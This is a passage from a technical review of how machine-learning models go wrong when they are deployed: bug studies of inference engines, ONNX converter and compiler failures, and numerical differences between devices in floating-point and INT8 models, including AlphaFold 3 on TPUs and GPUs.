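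The environment category mixes platform-dependent faults with others. The clearest platform-dependent examples are the 138 cases of an incompatible backend, or 13 percent of all causes. In one, an operation that copies data in llama.cpp crashed when it used Metal, Apple's interface to the GPU. Another 98 cases involved incompatible software versions. These can affect any chip, so they depend on the platform only if the platform includes its software versions. The remaining 65 involved problems with other software that the engine needs, such as a package missing from a ready-made installation of vLLM, which would have affected everyone who used that installation.

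Other categories also contain platform-dependent faults, so the 13 percent figure is probably too low. In one llama.cpp bug, two dimensions of a table of numbers were mixed up in the code for OpenCL, another interface to the GPU. The study classes this as an incorrect assignment, under errors in the engine's functions, but it would affect only people who used OpenCL. Platform-independent faults are easier to recognise when they involve the text itself. For example, llama.cpp once split words such as "china" into the wrong tokens, which would affect users on any device.

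Local engines also differ in how they support different hardware, which affects where their bugs appear. In llama.cpp, developers write operators by hand for each backend, and operators account for 16 percent of the bugs. MLC-LLM instead uses the TVM compiler to prepare a model for each backend. The conversion tools, which include this step, account for 28 percent of MLC-LLM's bugs.

Environment problems usually cause crashes. Only about 5 percent of their symptoms were unexpected output, compared with 20 percent for errors in the engine's functions. But if a kernel for one backend calculates the wrong numbers, as in the OpenCL example, researchers may well class the bug as an error in the engine's functions. The low figure for environment problems therefore doesn't establish that platform-dependent faults are rarely silent.

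A platform-dependent fault can freeze a phone without causing a crash or a wrong answer. Oliveira mentions a known problem with MLC-LLM on phones with Qualcomm Adreno GPUs. If developers package a model's weights in a particular layout, the phone's whole interface freezes for 20 to 50 seconds when the model first runs. A different layout avoids the problem. MLC-LLM does not support testing on an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone, so a developer would need a phone with an Adreno GPU to see the freeze.

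The bug reports in this study end in December 2024 and do not cover newer local engines such as LiteRT-LM, which Oliveira chose for his game.

### Comparing the three collections

The table below shows the three sets of results side by side. Some rows overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| | Phone apps | TensorFlow.js software | Language-model engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 304 | 700 | 929 |
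| Reports end | June 2020 | before December 2021 | December 2024 |
| **Stage** | | | |
| Setup or integration | 12.5% | 71% together with inference | 15% |
| Conversion | 48.4% | smallest of six stages | 14% |
| Inference | 36.2% | 71% together with setup | 71% |
| **Visibility** | | | |
| Crash, error or failure to start | about 80% | 66% | 65% |
| Wrong or unexpected output | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Too slow or too much memory | 9% | 17% | 6% |
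| **Cause** | | | |
| Clearly platform-dependent | not counted | at least 16% of faults | at least 13% of causes |

The studies' stages do not match exactly. Chen and colleagues count a model's failure to load under integration, Quan and colleagues give it a separate stage, and Liu and colleagues usually count it under inference. This exaggerates the difference between the engines' 71 percent and the phones' 36 percent. The need for conversion also varies between engines. vLLM, for example, can load many models in the format their developers publish.

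The figures for wrong output are close, but they count different kinds of faults. The phone figure includes many mistakes by app developers, such as preparing an image incorrectly, which the engine figure excludes. The browser figure includes some faults that did not affect the model's answers, such as a failure to switch from WebGL to the CPU. Without these and other miscellaneous cases, it would fall from 16 to about 11 percent.

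The meaning of "crash" varies between studies. Quan and colleagues classify running out of memory as poor performance rather than a crash, even if the program stops completely. The phone study has a separate category for memory problems.

Comparisons within each collection are safer. In all three, crashes and other obvious failures outnumber wrong outputs by at least four to one. However, public reports understate silent faults, and none of the studies counted how many apps or devices worked properly. Their percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a particular phone is to give a wrong answer.

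## How can conversion and compilation change a model?

Researchers cannot tell from bug reports how often a converted model gives wrong answers, but they can convert many models and compare each one with its original. In these experiments, conversion has changed models' answers much more often than compilation has. However, in some of the worst cases, the converted model was sound and the images had been prepared in the wrong way for it.

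### How a converter works

Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, divide a typical ONNX converter into five stages.

1. **Loading.** The converter turns the framework's model into a graph. For a PyTorch model, it runs the code on an example input and records the operators that the code executes. This method, tracing, misses any branch of the code that the example does not use.
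2. **Node conversion.** The converter replaces each operator with ONNX operators that should do the same job. For example, PyTorch has one function that finds both the largest number in each row of a table and its position. The ONNX version needs two operators, ReduceMax for the number and ArgMax for the position.
3. **Optimization.** The converter simplifies the graph, for instance by merging operators or removing unused ones.
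4. **Export.** It writes the graph and weights to a file.
5. **Validation.** It checks that the file obeys the ONNX rules and, in some converters, that the new model's outputs match the original's.

Node conversion is hard partly because ONNX keeps changing. By 2023, its operator set had gone through 18 versions, which added 149 operators and made 217 updates to existing ones.

### A translation that fits but is wrong

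Tensor layout, the order in which a model stores the dimensions of its data, is a common source of trouble. One framework may store a colour picture as (1, 3, 224, 224), meaning one image, three colour channels, 224 rows and 224 columns. Another may expect (1, 224, 224, 3), with the channels last. Converters bridge the gap with an operator called Transpose, which rearranges the dimensions. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *FetaFix*, point out that two different settings give the expected shape:

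- [0, 2, 3, 1] puts the rows first, then the columns, then the channels.
- [0, 3, 2, 1] puts the columns first, then the rows, then the channels.

Both results have the shape (1, 224, 224, 3), so both pass a shape check. But the setting [0, 3, 2, 1] swaps rows and columns, which flips the picture across its diagonal, so a standing pedestrian appears to be lying down. The shape stays the same only because the picture is square. If it were 224 by 320, the swap would produce the wrong shape and a later step would probably stop with an error.

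Other operators can also hide a layout fault. Flatten, for example, turns a table of any shape into one long list. Tables of shape (1, 3, 32, 32) and (1, 32, 32, 3) both become lists of 3,072 numbers, but in a different order, so the next layer multiplies most of the numbers by the wrong weights.

A converted graph can also look different from the original and still be correct. For example, a converter may delete a Pad operator, which adds a border around an image, and give the next convolution an equivalent padding setting. Comparing the two graphs is therefore not enough to tell whether a conversion worked, and testers also have to run both models.

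### Failures of ONNX converters

Jajal and colleagues first surveyed 92 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, of whom 39 used ONNX. When asked whether they commonly had problems with it, 32 of the 54 who answered said yes. Of those 32, 19 mentioned crashes and 19 mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models. Only about 4 percent of the people invited took part, and those who had struggled with ONNX may have been more willing to reply.

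The researchers then studied 200 closed GitHub issues, 100 each from PyTorch's own ONNX exporter and from tf2onnx, which converts TensorFlow models. Of these failures, 148, or 74 percent, occurred during node conversion. Crashes accounted for 56 percent of the failures. In another 33 percent, the converter produced a model that was valid in form but did not compute what the original did.

The four most common causes had quite different effects:

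| Cause | Crashes | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software | 47 | 7 |
| Mismatched operator or data types | 22 | 30 |
| Errors in the converter's algorithms | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong tensor shapes | 9 | 11 |

Incompatible software usually causes an obvious failure, whereas a type error is more likely to produce a wrong model than a crash. The 33 percent figure is about twice the share of wrong outputs in the collections from phones, browsers and language-model engines. Part of the gap may arise because Jajal and colleagues filtered for issues that led to a code change.

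They also tested two ideas about why converters fail. The first was that larger updates to ONNX's operator set cause more failures. They counted the changes in each version and the failures reported before the next version, and found a weak correlation of 0.34. They rejected the hypothesis, but that conclusion is too strong. After they dropped some versions and merged others, about 11 data points seem to have remained, too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. They also had to match failures to versions by date because the reports often did not name the version.

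The other hypothesis was that certain model structures cause failures. The study tested this on 1,761 real models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and on 3,544 artificial ones generated with NNSmith, a program that builds random valid networks. It converted each model to ONNX, ran it in ONNX Runtime, and compared its outputs with the original's.

Of the 2,593 conversions of real models that produced a working model, only 20 gave outputs that did not match. Mismatches were much more common among artificial models, occurring in 320 of the 1,244 that ran. Nearly all the operators in the mismatching models also appeared in correct ones, so no single operator explained the mismatches. But 312 of the 320 contained a short sequence of operators that never occurred in a correct model, which Jajal and colleagues took as support for their hypothesis.

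The evidence against the suspicious sequences is modest. The TensorFlow comparison included 220 mismatching models but only 43 correct ones, so many harmless sequences would be absent from the correct group by chance. The suspicious sequences were not tested separately.

The definition of a mismatch was also extremely strict, since a difference of 0.0000001 or more in any output number counted. In FP32, the next number after 1 is about 0.00000012 larger, so outputs of 1 or more had to be identical to count as matching. Some of the 320 mismatches are probably ordinary rounding. This strictness also makes the result for real models more impressive.

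### Converting classifiers between frameworks

Conversions from one training framework to another have a much worse record. Louloudakis (2025) describes a differential testing tool called DeltaNN in his Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*. Differential testing means running the same model and input on two or more platforms and examining the differences.

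Louloudakis tested three image classifiers, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3, each in Keras, PyTorch, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite versions. He converted every version to the other three frameworks, usually through ONNX, which made 36 conversions. He then ran the models using the TVM compiler and compared their highest-ranked labels on 5,500 ImageNet photographs.

Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 10 changed no labels, and 15 produced working models that labeled some inputs differently from the originals. Four of these 15 changed between 3 and 10 percent of the labels. The other 11 changed about a third or more, and converting ResNet101 from TensorFlow Lite to Keras changed every label.

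FetaFix, the tool that Louloudakis and colleagues built next, finds and repairs the causes of such disagreements. It works in four steps:

1. It tries the image preparation of both frameworks, then corrects the input's size and layout if they differ from the original's.
2. It runs both models on images that they label alike and images that they label differently, and ranks the layers by how many of their values behave unusually on the latter.
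3. Starting with the most suspicious layer, it copies weights, settings or pieces of the graph from the original.
4. It keeps a change only if the two models then agree on more images.

The tool fully repaired 12 of the 15 conversions, improved two and failed on one. The repairs also held on 10,000 photographs from a separate collection. These six cases show the range of causes:

| Conversion | Labels changed before | Labels changed after | What needed repair |
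|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, Keras to PyTorch | 83% | 0% | image preparation |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow Lite to Keras | 100% | 0% | padding and surplus outputs |
| InceptionV3, PyTorch to Keras | 32% | 0% | image preparation, input size and layout |
| MobileNetV2, Keras to TensorFlow Lite | 49% | 0.3% | image preparation and weights |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite | 9.7% | 0% | weights |
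| ResNet101, TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite | 2.7% | 2.7% | no repair found |

DeltaNN's figure of 15 bad conversions out of 36 overstates how often converters damage models. In five of the 15, including three in which more than two-thirds of the labels changed, the only error was in image preparation. The converted models still expected images prepared as in the original framework but received images prepared for the new one. This is a serious deployment mistake, and one that phone developers often make, but it is not a fault in the converter.

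The number of repaired faults should also be read with caution. FetaFix found 755 differences between original and converted models, and repairing 462 of them brought the models into closer agreement. Of those 462, 430 were differences in weights from four conversions, so a few underlying causes probably account for most of them. Many of the other 293 differences were harmless rewrites, such as a Pad operator merged into a convolution.

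It can be hard to tell which tool caused a weight problem. When Louloudakis converted InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, about 4 percent of the labels changed. The weights had shifted by only 0.0003 on average, and copying the original weights back removed every disagreement. He attributes the shift both to TensorFlow's converter, which he found had quantized the model by default without a warning, and to tf2onnx, which then mishandled the file. He used tf2onnx only because he needed an ONNX version to load into TVM, so deploying the model in an ordinary phone app would not have involved that step.

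### What compilers change

DeltaNN tested three FP32 image classifiers, compiled with TVM at three optimization levels, on four GPUs ranging from a server card to a small development board. No highest-ranked label changed, even at the highest level, which allows "fast math" that breaks the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic when this makes the program faster. However, one model ran about 81 percent slower on the development board at the highest level than at the lowest. The results cover only these three classifiers and one compiler, and the study did not vary the optimizations that TVM applies to individual kernels.

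A compiler runs a series of passes, each of which replaces a particular pattern in the graph with something more efficient. The main types of pass can fail in different ways.

Operator fusion merges neighbouring operators into one kernel, such as an addition and the ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) that follows it. The intermediate result then does not have to be written to memory and read back. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that fusion can regroup or reorder arithmetic, which causes rounding differences that can change a close decision.

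Constant folding calculates in advance any part of the graph that does not depend on the input. A mistake in this calculation becomes part of the compiled model and affects every answer that uses the stored value. Converters also fold constants, and one of the tf2onnx issues that Jajal and colleagues studied involved incorrect folding. Optimization accounted for 14 of the 100 tf2onnx failures and only five of the 100 from PyTorch's exporter. Jajal and colleagues suggest that tf2onnx's maintainers, who belong to the ONNX project, may know less about how TensorFlow models behave.

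Layout passes move or remove steps that rearrange data. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pass in TVM for graphs that rearrange two tables and then join them. The pass joins the tables first, so it needs only one rearrangement. This is valid only if both tables need the same rearrangement. If a faulty pass did not check this, and the original graph flipped one square table across its diagonal but left the other alone, the new graph would flip both. The result would have the right shape but the wrong contents.

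Memory planning decides which results can share memory. Shen and colleagues found a bug in TVM's planner that made the compiler crash only when a certain memory operator appeared inside a certain kind of block. TVM's own tests included the operator but not the block around it, so they never reached the faulty code.

Optimization has long been a source of bugs in these compilers. Jajal and colleagues took their categories from a 2021 catalogue of deep learning compiler bugs by Qingchao Shen and co-workers. Of the catalogued bugs in the part of the compiler that loads models, 63 percent caused crashes and 28 percent produced wrong models, much as in ONNX converters. Algorithmic errors were a more common cause in compilers than in converters, where incompatibilities were more common, probably because compilers do far more optimization.

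Newer results show that such bugs are still plentiful. Shen and colleagues extracted patterns from the tests developers had written for each pass in TVM and ONNX Runtime, and inserted them into other graphs. In two weeks they found 56 unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 42 and fixed 24. In a separate 12-hour comparison, their method found 42 bugs and NNSmith found five. NNSmith's random networks reached only about a quarter of the branches in TVM's optimization code, so Jajal and colleagues' artificial models, which NNSmith generated, may also have missed many optimizer bugs. These results do not show how often a real model triggers such a bug, because the researchers built the graphs to provoke failures.

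### What a careful converter could guarantee

A converter could stop whenever it cannot translate an operator exactly, keep the weights identical bit for bit unless the developer asks for quantization, and report every change to the input's size, layout or number format. FetaFix's results suggest that these measures would have exposed several of the bad conversions. In one test, Louloudakis and colleagues changed ResNet101's input from 224 by 224 to 299 by 299 pixels during conversion. The converter gave no warning, and 37 percent of the labels changed.

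A converter could also record how the original model expects its images to be prepared, though it cannot make an app follow the instructions.

It is harder to guarantee that the converted model behaves like the original, because nobody can test every input. If two models disagree on 1 percent of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37 percent chance of showing no disagreement. To show with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 such tests with no disagreements.

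Li and colleagues developed a more efficient way to set such limits. Their method makes small random changes to an input, runs the original and compiled models on each version, and stops once there is enough evidence to pass or fail the compiled model. They made 840 checks using two compilers, PyTorch's TorchInductor and NVIDIA's TensorRT, with a limit of one disagreement in a thousand. The compiled model passed 817 checks and failed four, and 19 were inconclusive.

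This is good evidence that compilation usually preserves a model's decisions, but each verdict covers only slight variations on one input, which may not resemble the inputs the model receives in use. The evidence also doesn't show whether the original model was right. A guarantee for every input would need an exact mathematical definition of each operator, which some engineers in the aircraft industry are trying to write.

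Without such a guarantee, a conversion that stops with an error is much safer than one that produces a wrong model without warning. The developer sees the error before release and has no faulty model to deploy, whereas a wrong model can pass a quick trial and reach users. A wrong model is also harder to diagnose because, as *Productively Deploying Emerging Models on Emerging Platforms* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes, the fault shows only in the final result and not in the step that caused it.

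Feng and colleagues found that one Qualcomm backend calculated 1035 − 1031 as 5 in 16-bit floating point. That format can represent 1035, 1031 and the correct answer, 4, exactly, so rounding cannot explain the error. It would be obvious in a program that did only this subtraction, but in a large network it might only change a few scores. To find such faults, the researchers record each operator's inputs and outputs on a mature platform, then move the operators to the new platform one at a time and check each against the recording.

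An error message is safer than a silent fault only if the developer handles the error well, because workarounds like those Chen and colleagues found on phones can introduce silent faults.

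## Why do two devices give different answers from the same model file?

A correctly converted model file specifies the operators and the weights, but not the order in which a kernel adds the products inside a convolution or exactly how it rounds the total. Kernel developers choose the order and rounding that run fastest on each chip. Two devices can therefore run the same file, with no fault in either, and calculate slightly different scores. If the two highest scores are close, the devices may give different labels.

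### The order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so computers must round the results of most calculations. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with a toy format that keeps only one significant digit. In this format, (7 + 4) − 5 is 5, because 11 rounds to 10, but 7 + (4 − 5) is 6, which is correct. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that regrouping the numbers can change the result.

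FP32 keeps 24 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, which rounds back down. The same three numbers therefore give two different totals:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Both calculations follow the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic.

Few sums in a neural network are this lopsided, so changing the order usually affects only the last digits. But the sums are long. A convolution that covers 3 by 3 patches across 256 channels adds 2,304 products for each output number. A processor with 256-bit vector instructions can keep eight FP32 running totals at once and combine them at the end, while one with 512-bit instructions can keep 16, so the two processors group the same products differently.

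GPUs also have several methods for computing a convolution. The simplest turns it into one large matrix multiplication. The Winograd method first transforms the image and the weights to reduce the number of multiplications, but the transformations add further rounding.

### When rounding changes a label

Suppose that on one device the top label's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m. On a second device, the top label's score changes by d₁ and the runner-up's by d₂. The predicted label changes if d₂ − d₁ is greater than m. If the changes are around one ten-millionth, the prediction can change only when the two scores are almost exactly tied.

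Schlögl and colleagues give two examples from a clothing classifier. For one photograph, the model's confidence in the label "shirt" was 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. For another, the top label was "shirt" on the Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, but "coat" on the AMD processor, with 0.49999996. Neither answer is evidence of a fault, since the model's confidence in the two labels was almost equal. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless as long as the leading answer is well ahead.

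Early research on deployment looked mainly at accuracy. In *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019), Guo and colleagues moved two types of network from PCs to phones and browsers, and found that both migration and quantization still caused compatibility and reliability problems. Accuracy can miss disagreement between devices, because two devices can have the same accuracy even when each gets ten images wrong that the other gets right.

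Schlögl and colleagues compared the output scores of image classifiers run in TensorFlow 2.5.0 on 75 platforms, 64 using CPUs and 11 using GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of scores. The predicted labels rarely changed, so the differences did not show up in the usual accuracy figures.

Each CPU gave exactly the same output each time it ran a model, but different CPUs gave between three and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. The outputs differed mainly because the CPUs' vector instructions had different widths. The number of cores also mattered. Nine types of processor gave five different outputs with two cores each but only three with 16, because each core's share of the work was then too small to use the widest instructions.

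The GPUs were less predictable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same GPU. Before the first inference, TensorFlow timed each available convolution method once on that GPU and kept the fastest. Other activity on the machine could affect the timing and change which method TensorFlow chose. In 33 runs of one model with the same input on an NVIDIA P100, Schlögl and colleagues saw six different sequences of methods and four different outputs.

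These differences make it harder to reconstruct what a model did. In *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021), an engineer points out that auditors may want to replay a car control system's decisions exactly. Even in the best case, the developers would have to track every driver version and test that each deployment is reproducible.

### AlphaFold 3 on six platforms

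Rounding differences matter more if a model regularly chooses between nearly equal options. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, is designed to do this. For each random seed (a number that fixes its random choices), it generates and scores five candidate structures. Its main output is the highest-scoring candidate.

In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 with the same inputs, weights, seeds and settings on two generations of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), three NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel CPU. The main comparison used five seeds for each of 60 proteins with a small molecule (a ligand) attached, giving 300 predictions on each TPU and 300 on the L4 GPU. He registered his analysis plan before the main runs began.

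To measure how much predictions vary for reasons other than the platform, Pazienza also recompiled the model on the same platform and compared predictions from different seeds. He counted a structure as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its experimental position and the structure passed a set of physical checks.

| What changed | Different top candidate | Switched between correct and incorrect |
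|---|---|---|
| Compiled again, either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Compiled again, L4 GPU | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4 GPU | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed, TPU v6e | not comparable | 9.7% |

Moving between the two TPUs changed the top candidate in nearly one in five predictions, although both used the same compiler version and precision settings. Pazienza later found that the compiler had produced different programs for the two chips.

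The L4's results vary between compilations for the same kind of reason as the P100's. The compiler times alternative kernels and selects the fastest, and turning this off made the L4's results repeatable. A comparison of two GPUs therefore needs to account for the differences that recompilation alone causes. In a follow-up, the top candidate differed between NVIDIA's A100 and H100 in 20.7 percent of predictions, about twice the rate from recompiling on either one. AlphaFold 3's developers had verified its numerical accuracy on both GPUs. Between the L4 and the A100, the top candidate differed in 12 percent of predictions, which is not clearly more than recompilation causes.

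The structures hardly differed between the TPUs, with the ligand shifting by a median of 0.0165 ångströms, versus 0.186 for a new seed. The top candidate changed so often because the scores were close. The median gap between the best two scores was 0.0012, and moving to another platform typically changed a score by 0.0003 to 0.0006. Among the fifth of predictions with the smallest gaps, 38.3 percent had a different top candidate on the other TPU, compared with 6.7 percent among the fifth with the largest gaps.

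Pazienza chose this analysis after seeing the main results, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparisons. But a later experiment supports it. He added small random errors to AlphaFold 3's intermediate results on a single TPU, and even the smallest errors changed some of the top candidates.

Low precision made near ties harder to resolve consistently. The largest part of AlphaFold 3 uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Some later calculations have no fixed precision, so each platform uses its own default: bfloat16 on the TPUs, TF32 (11 digits) on the GPUs, and FP32 on the CPU. Pazienza tried two changes, running the bfloat16 part in FP32 and requesting the highest precision for matrix multiplication. With either change alone, the TPU v6e and the L4 still disagreed on about 20 percent of predictions. With both, any two of the five TPUs and GPUs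 disagreed on only 0.3 to 2 percent, but AlphaFold 3 took about 1.5 times as long to run.

A setting for "deterministic" operations made the L4 repeat its own results exactly, but the L4 still disagreed with the TPU v6e in 21 percent of predictions.

The 18 to 21 percent figures are specific to AlphaFold 3 and shouldn't be applied to other models. A photograph classifier, for example, seldom has to choose between five almost equally good answers. There were only about ten switches between correct and incorrect in each main comparison, so those percentages are imprecise. The direct evidence that a platform can change which answer a model returns is much stronger, and Pazienza found the same effect on 72 new proteins. Agreement did not make the model more accurate. With the high-precision settings, 70.7 percent of the structures were correct on all five accelerators, compared with 70 to 71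 percent before.

### Integers and rescaling

Integer addition gives exactly the same total in any order, as long as no sum overflows. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 whichever operation comes first. An INT8 layer multiplies pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. No product can be larger than 16,384, and a 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so it has room for at least 131,000 products.

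The next step is less tidy. The kernel must convert the total to the scale of the layer's output, which means multiplying it by

(input scale × weight scale) / output scale

Suppose this factor is 0.00501 and the total is 500. The exact result is 2.505, which rounds to 3. A kernel that avoids floating-point arithmetic might approximate the factor as 5/1,024, because a chip can divide by 1,024 by shifting bits. The result is then 2.44, which rounds to 2. If the output scale is 0.05 and the zero point is 0, one device passes 0.15 to the next layer and the other passes 0.10.

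Real kernels approximate the factor far more finely than this, so their results differ only when the exact result is very close to halfway between two integers. Kernels can also round exact halves differently, so one may round 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, while another rounds it away from zero, to 3. Such cases are rare, but a layer can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers, and each difference feeds into the layers that follow.

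Differences between kernels are also much larger in INT8 than in FP32. The results of two FP32 kernels typically differ in the last few of 24 binary digits, while those of two INT8 kernels that round differently are a whole step apart, and the range has only 255 steps. This helps explain why quantized models can disagree more often than FP32 models, even though quantized sums are exact.

In *The Integer Alibi* (2026), Teng-Ruei Chen (not the Chen who led the phone study) used the exact sums to find where such differences begin. Chen ran quantized Qwen3 language models on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 and changed only the INT8 kernel, using one from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Both kernels received identical integers from each of the 196 layers in the smaller model.

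The outputs differed in 188 of the 196 layers, but only in about five numbers per million. No difference was larger than one step in bfloat16, these layers' output format. The sums could not have caused the differences, so the differences must have arisen when the kernels applied the scales and rounded.

Chen also tested an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, whose sums, unlike those in INT8, depend on the order of addition. As the number of products in each sum grew from 512 to 32,768, the share of FP8 outputs that differed rose from 8 to 53 percent. For INT8, the share stayed between about two and eight per million. The two experiments had different designs, so the ratio between their results means little, but the contrast is what we would expect if INT8 sums are exact. The small INT8 differences still changed all 64 texts that the smaller model wrote in the largest test.

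### The same INT8 file on different hardware

Chen's two kernels ran on one GPU, but Shin (2026) asked in *Is INT8 Portable?* whether INT8 models give the same answers on separate devices. Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, is concerned partly with vehicles that use a second computer to check the first.

The test used ResNet-50, an image classifier, in a single ONNX file that contained the quantization scales. Shin ran the file on four CPUs and used it to build a version for the GPU in an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Each device received the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and Shin counted how often each pair of devices gave the same top label.

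| Devices compared | Same INT8 kernel? | Same label, FP32 | Same label, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M-Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | no | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M-Nano and Intel Core i9 | no | 1,000 | 961 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | no | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | no | 1,000 | 958 |

The Jetson's CPU agreed perfectly with a Raspberry Pi, a different computer with a different chip, but disagreed with the GPU in its own system on 39 images. Shin concludes that agreement depends on the kernel rather than on how similar the devices seem, and that moving from a CPU to a GPU is no worse than moving between two CPUs with different kernels.

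Overall accuracy barely reflected these disagreements. INT8 accuracy was 75.0 percent on the Jetson's CPU and 76.2 percent on its GPU, and either would probably satisfy a developer who expected about 75 percent. Shin calls the changed labels neutral overall. That slightly understates their effect if both figures come from the same 1,000 images, because the GPU must then have gained a net 12 correct answers from only 39 disagreements.

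Shin also tried neural processors from two chip makers, both of which have their own tools for quantizing models. These tests produced much larger failures:

- **Qualcomm's processor** accepted the INT8 file and ran it without an error, but ignored the scales in it. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. The same file scored 0.753 on an Intel-compatible CPU, and a floating-point version scored 0.745 on the Qualcomm processor, so neither the file nor the chip was generally broken. When Qualcomm's own tool quantized the model, accuracy recovered to 0.735.
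- **DEEPX's compiler** refused the same kind of file and produced nothing that could run. It worked when Shin supplied the FP32 model and let the compiler quantize it, with an accuracy of 0.766.

Unlike the DEEPX failure, which was obvious, the Qualcomm failure is a silent fault. A simple accuracy test on the target device would have exposed it, but a check that the model compiles and runs would not.

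Devices are harder to compare when the manufacturer quantizes the model. The DEEPX processor and the CPU of its host computer agreed on 939 of 1,000 images, but they used different scales as well as different kernels, so the 61 disagreements can't be attributed to kernels alone. The quantizer made an even larger difference for DETR, a model that finds objects in pictures. When ONNX Runtime's tool quantized only the first part of the network, the detection score fell from 0.421 to 0.265. DEEPX's compiler quantized slightly more of the network, but the score stayed at about 0.438.

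Shin attributes the gap to how each tool set the scales. ONNX Runtime's tool used the largest value recorded during calibration, whereas DEEPX's used a moving average. Using the largest value means that one extreme value could make every step coarser. This explanation is plausible, but the tools also used different calibration images and input sizes, and Shin did not vary these one at a time.

INT8 was faster than FP32 on only two of the four CPUs. Those two have instructions for multiplying and adding several 8-bit numbers at once, and INT8 ran 1.83 and 2.11 times as fast as FP32 on them. The other two lack such instructions, and INT8 took 1.65 and 1.76 times as long. A developer who chooses INT8 for speed could therefore get a slower model as well as changed labels.

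### How strong is the evidence?

*Is INT8 Portable?* is a preprint and tested only one unit of each device. An unusual or damaged board could have affected a result, although 30 repeat runs in one later experiment gave identical output. The agreement figures come from one classifier and 1,000 images. Even with no disagreements in 1,000 trials, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The differences between 958 and 965 are too small to interpret.

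The rule about kernels is less certain than the individual figures. The claim that sharing a kernel is enough for two devices to agree is based on the only pair that shared one. Shin also inferred how the kernels behave from their inputs and outputs, without reading their source code.

The CPUs ran three different versions of ONNX Runtime, but this cannot explain every disagreement if they were all tested on the same images. The Jetson's CPU and the Raspberry Pi gave the same label for all 1,000 images, so the Jetson's CPU must have disagreed with the Intel processor on 42 of them, as the Raspberry Pi did. The Jetson's CPU and the Intel processor ran the same version.

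Shin describes the FP32 predictions as "bit-identical", but the experiment compared only the highest-ranked labels. Two devices can agree on every label even if all their scores differ in the last digit. Schlögl and colleagues found many different FP32 outputs but few changed labels. Shin's results support the claim that FP32 labels were more stable than INT8 labels on these devices, but they do not show that FP32 gives identical results everywhere.

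It is also unclear whether rescaling causes all the INT8 differences. Whether addition is exact depends on the instructions a kernel uses. Chen notes that oneDNN, a library for CPUs, first adds pairs of products in 16 bits on some processors that lack Intel's DL Boost instructions. If the sum of a pair is too large for 16 bits, the processor clips it, which makes the total wrong. The Intel processor in Shin's study lacks those instructions, but ONNX Runtime used a different library, MLAS, which may behave differently. Clipping could contribute to the two disagreements that involve the Intel processor, but the other two were about as large without clipping.

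These limits don't weaken the main practical finding much. If a developer tested the INT8 classifier on a Raspberry Pi and shipped it on a device with a different INT8 kernel, about 4 percent of its labels would change, probably without a meaningful drop in accuracy. The developer would have to compare the two devices' labels image by image to catch this.

Such comparisons only work if the model runs on the intended hardware. In one of Shin's tests, ONNX Runtime listed the backend for NVIDIA's TensorRT as available but silently ran the model on the CPU because it could not find a library file. The only sign was that each image took 11.83 milliseconds, compared with 0.41 after the repair.

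### Can power-of-two scales remove the differences?

If rescaling causes the difference, one remedy is to use only powers of two as scales. A scale of 0.05, for example, would become 1/16, or 0.0625. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding except with extremely large or small numbers. Two kernels can then apply the scales in a different order and still get the same result.

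When the converter changes the scale, it must also change the stored weights. With a zero point of 0, the integer 20 represents 1.0 at a scale of 0.05 but 1.25 at a scale of 1/16, so the converter must replace it with 16 to still represent 1.0. Chen's first experiment did not change the weights. The two kernels then produced identical text, but the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 157 percent.

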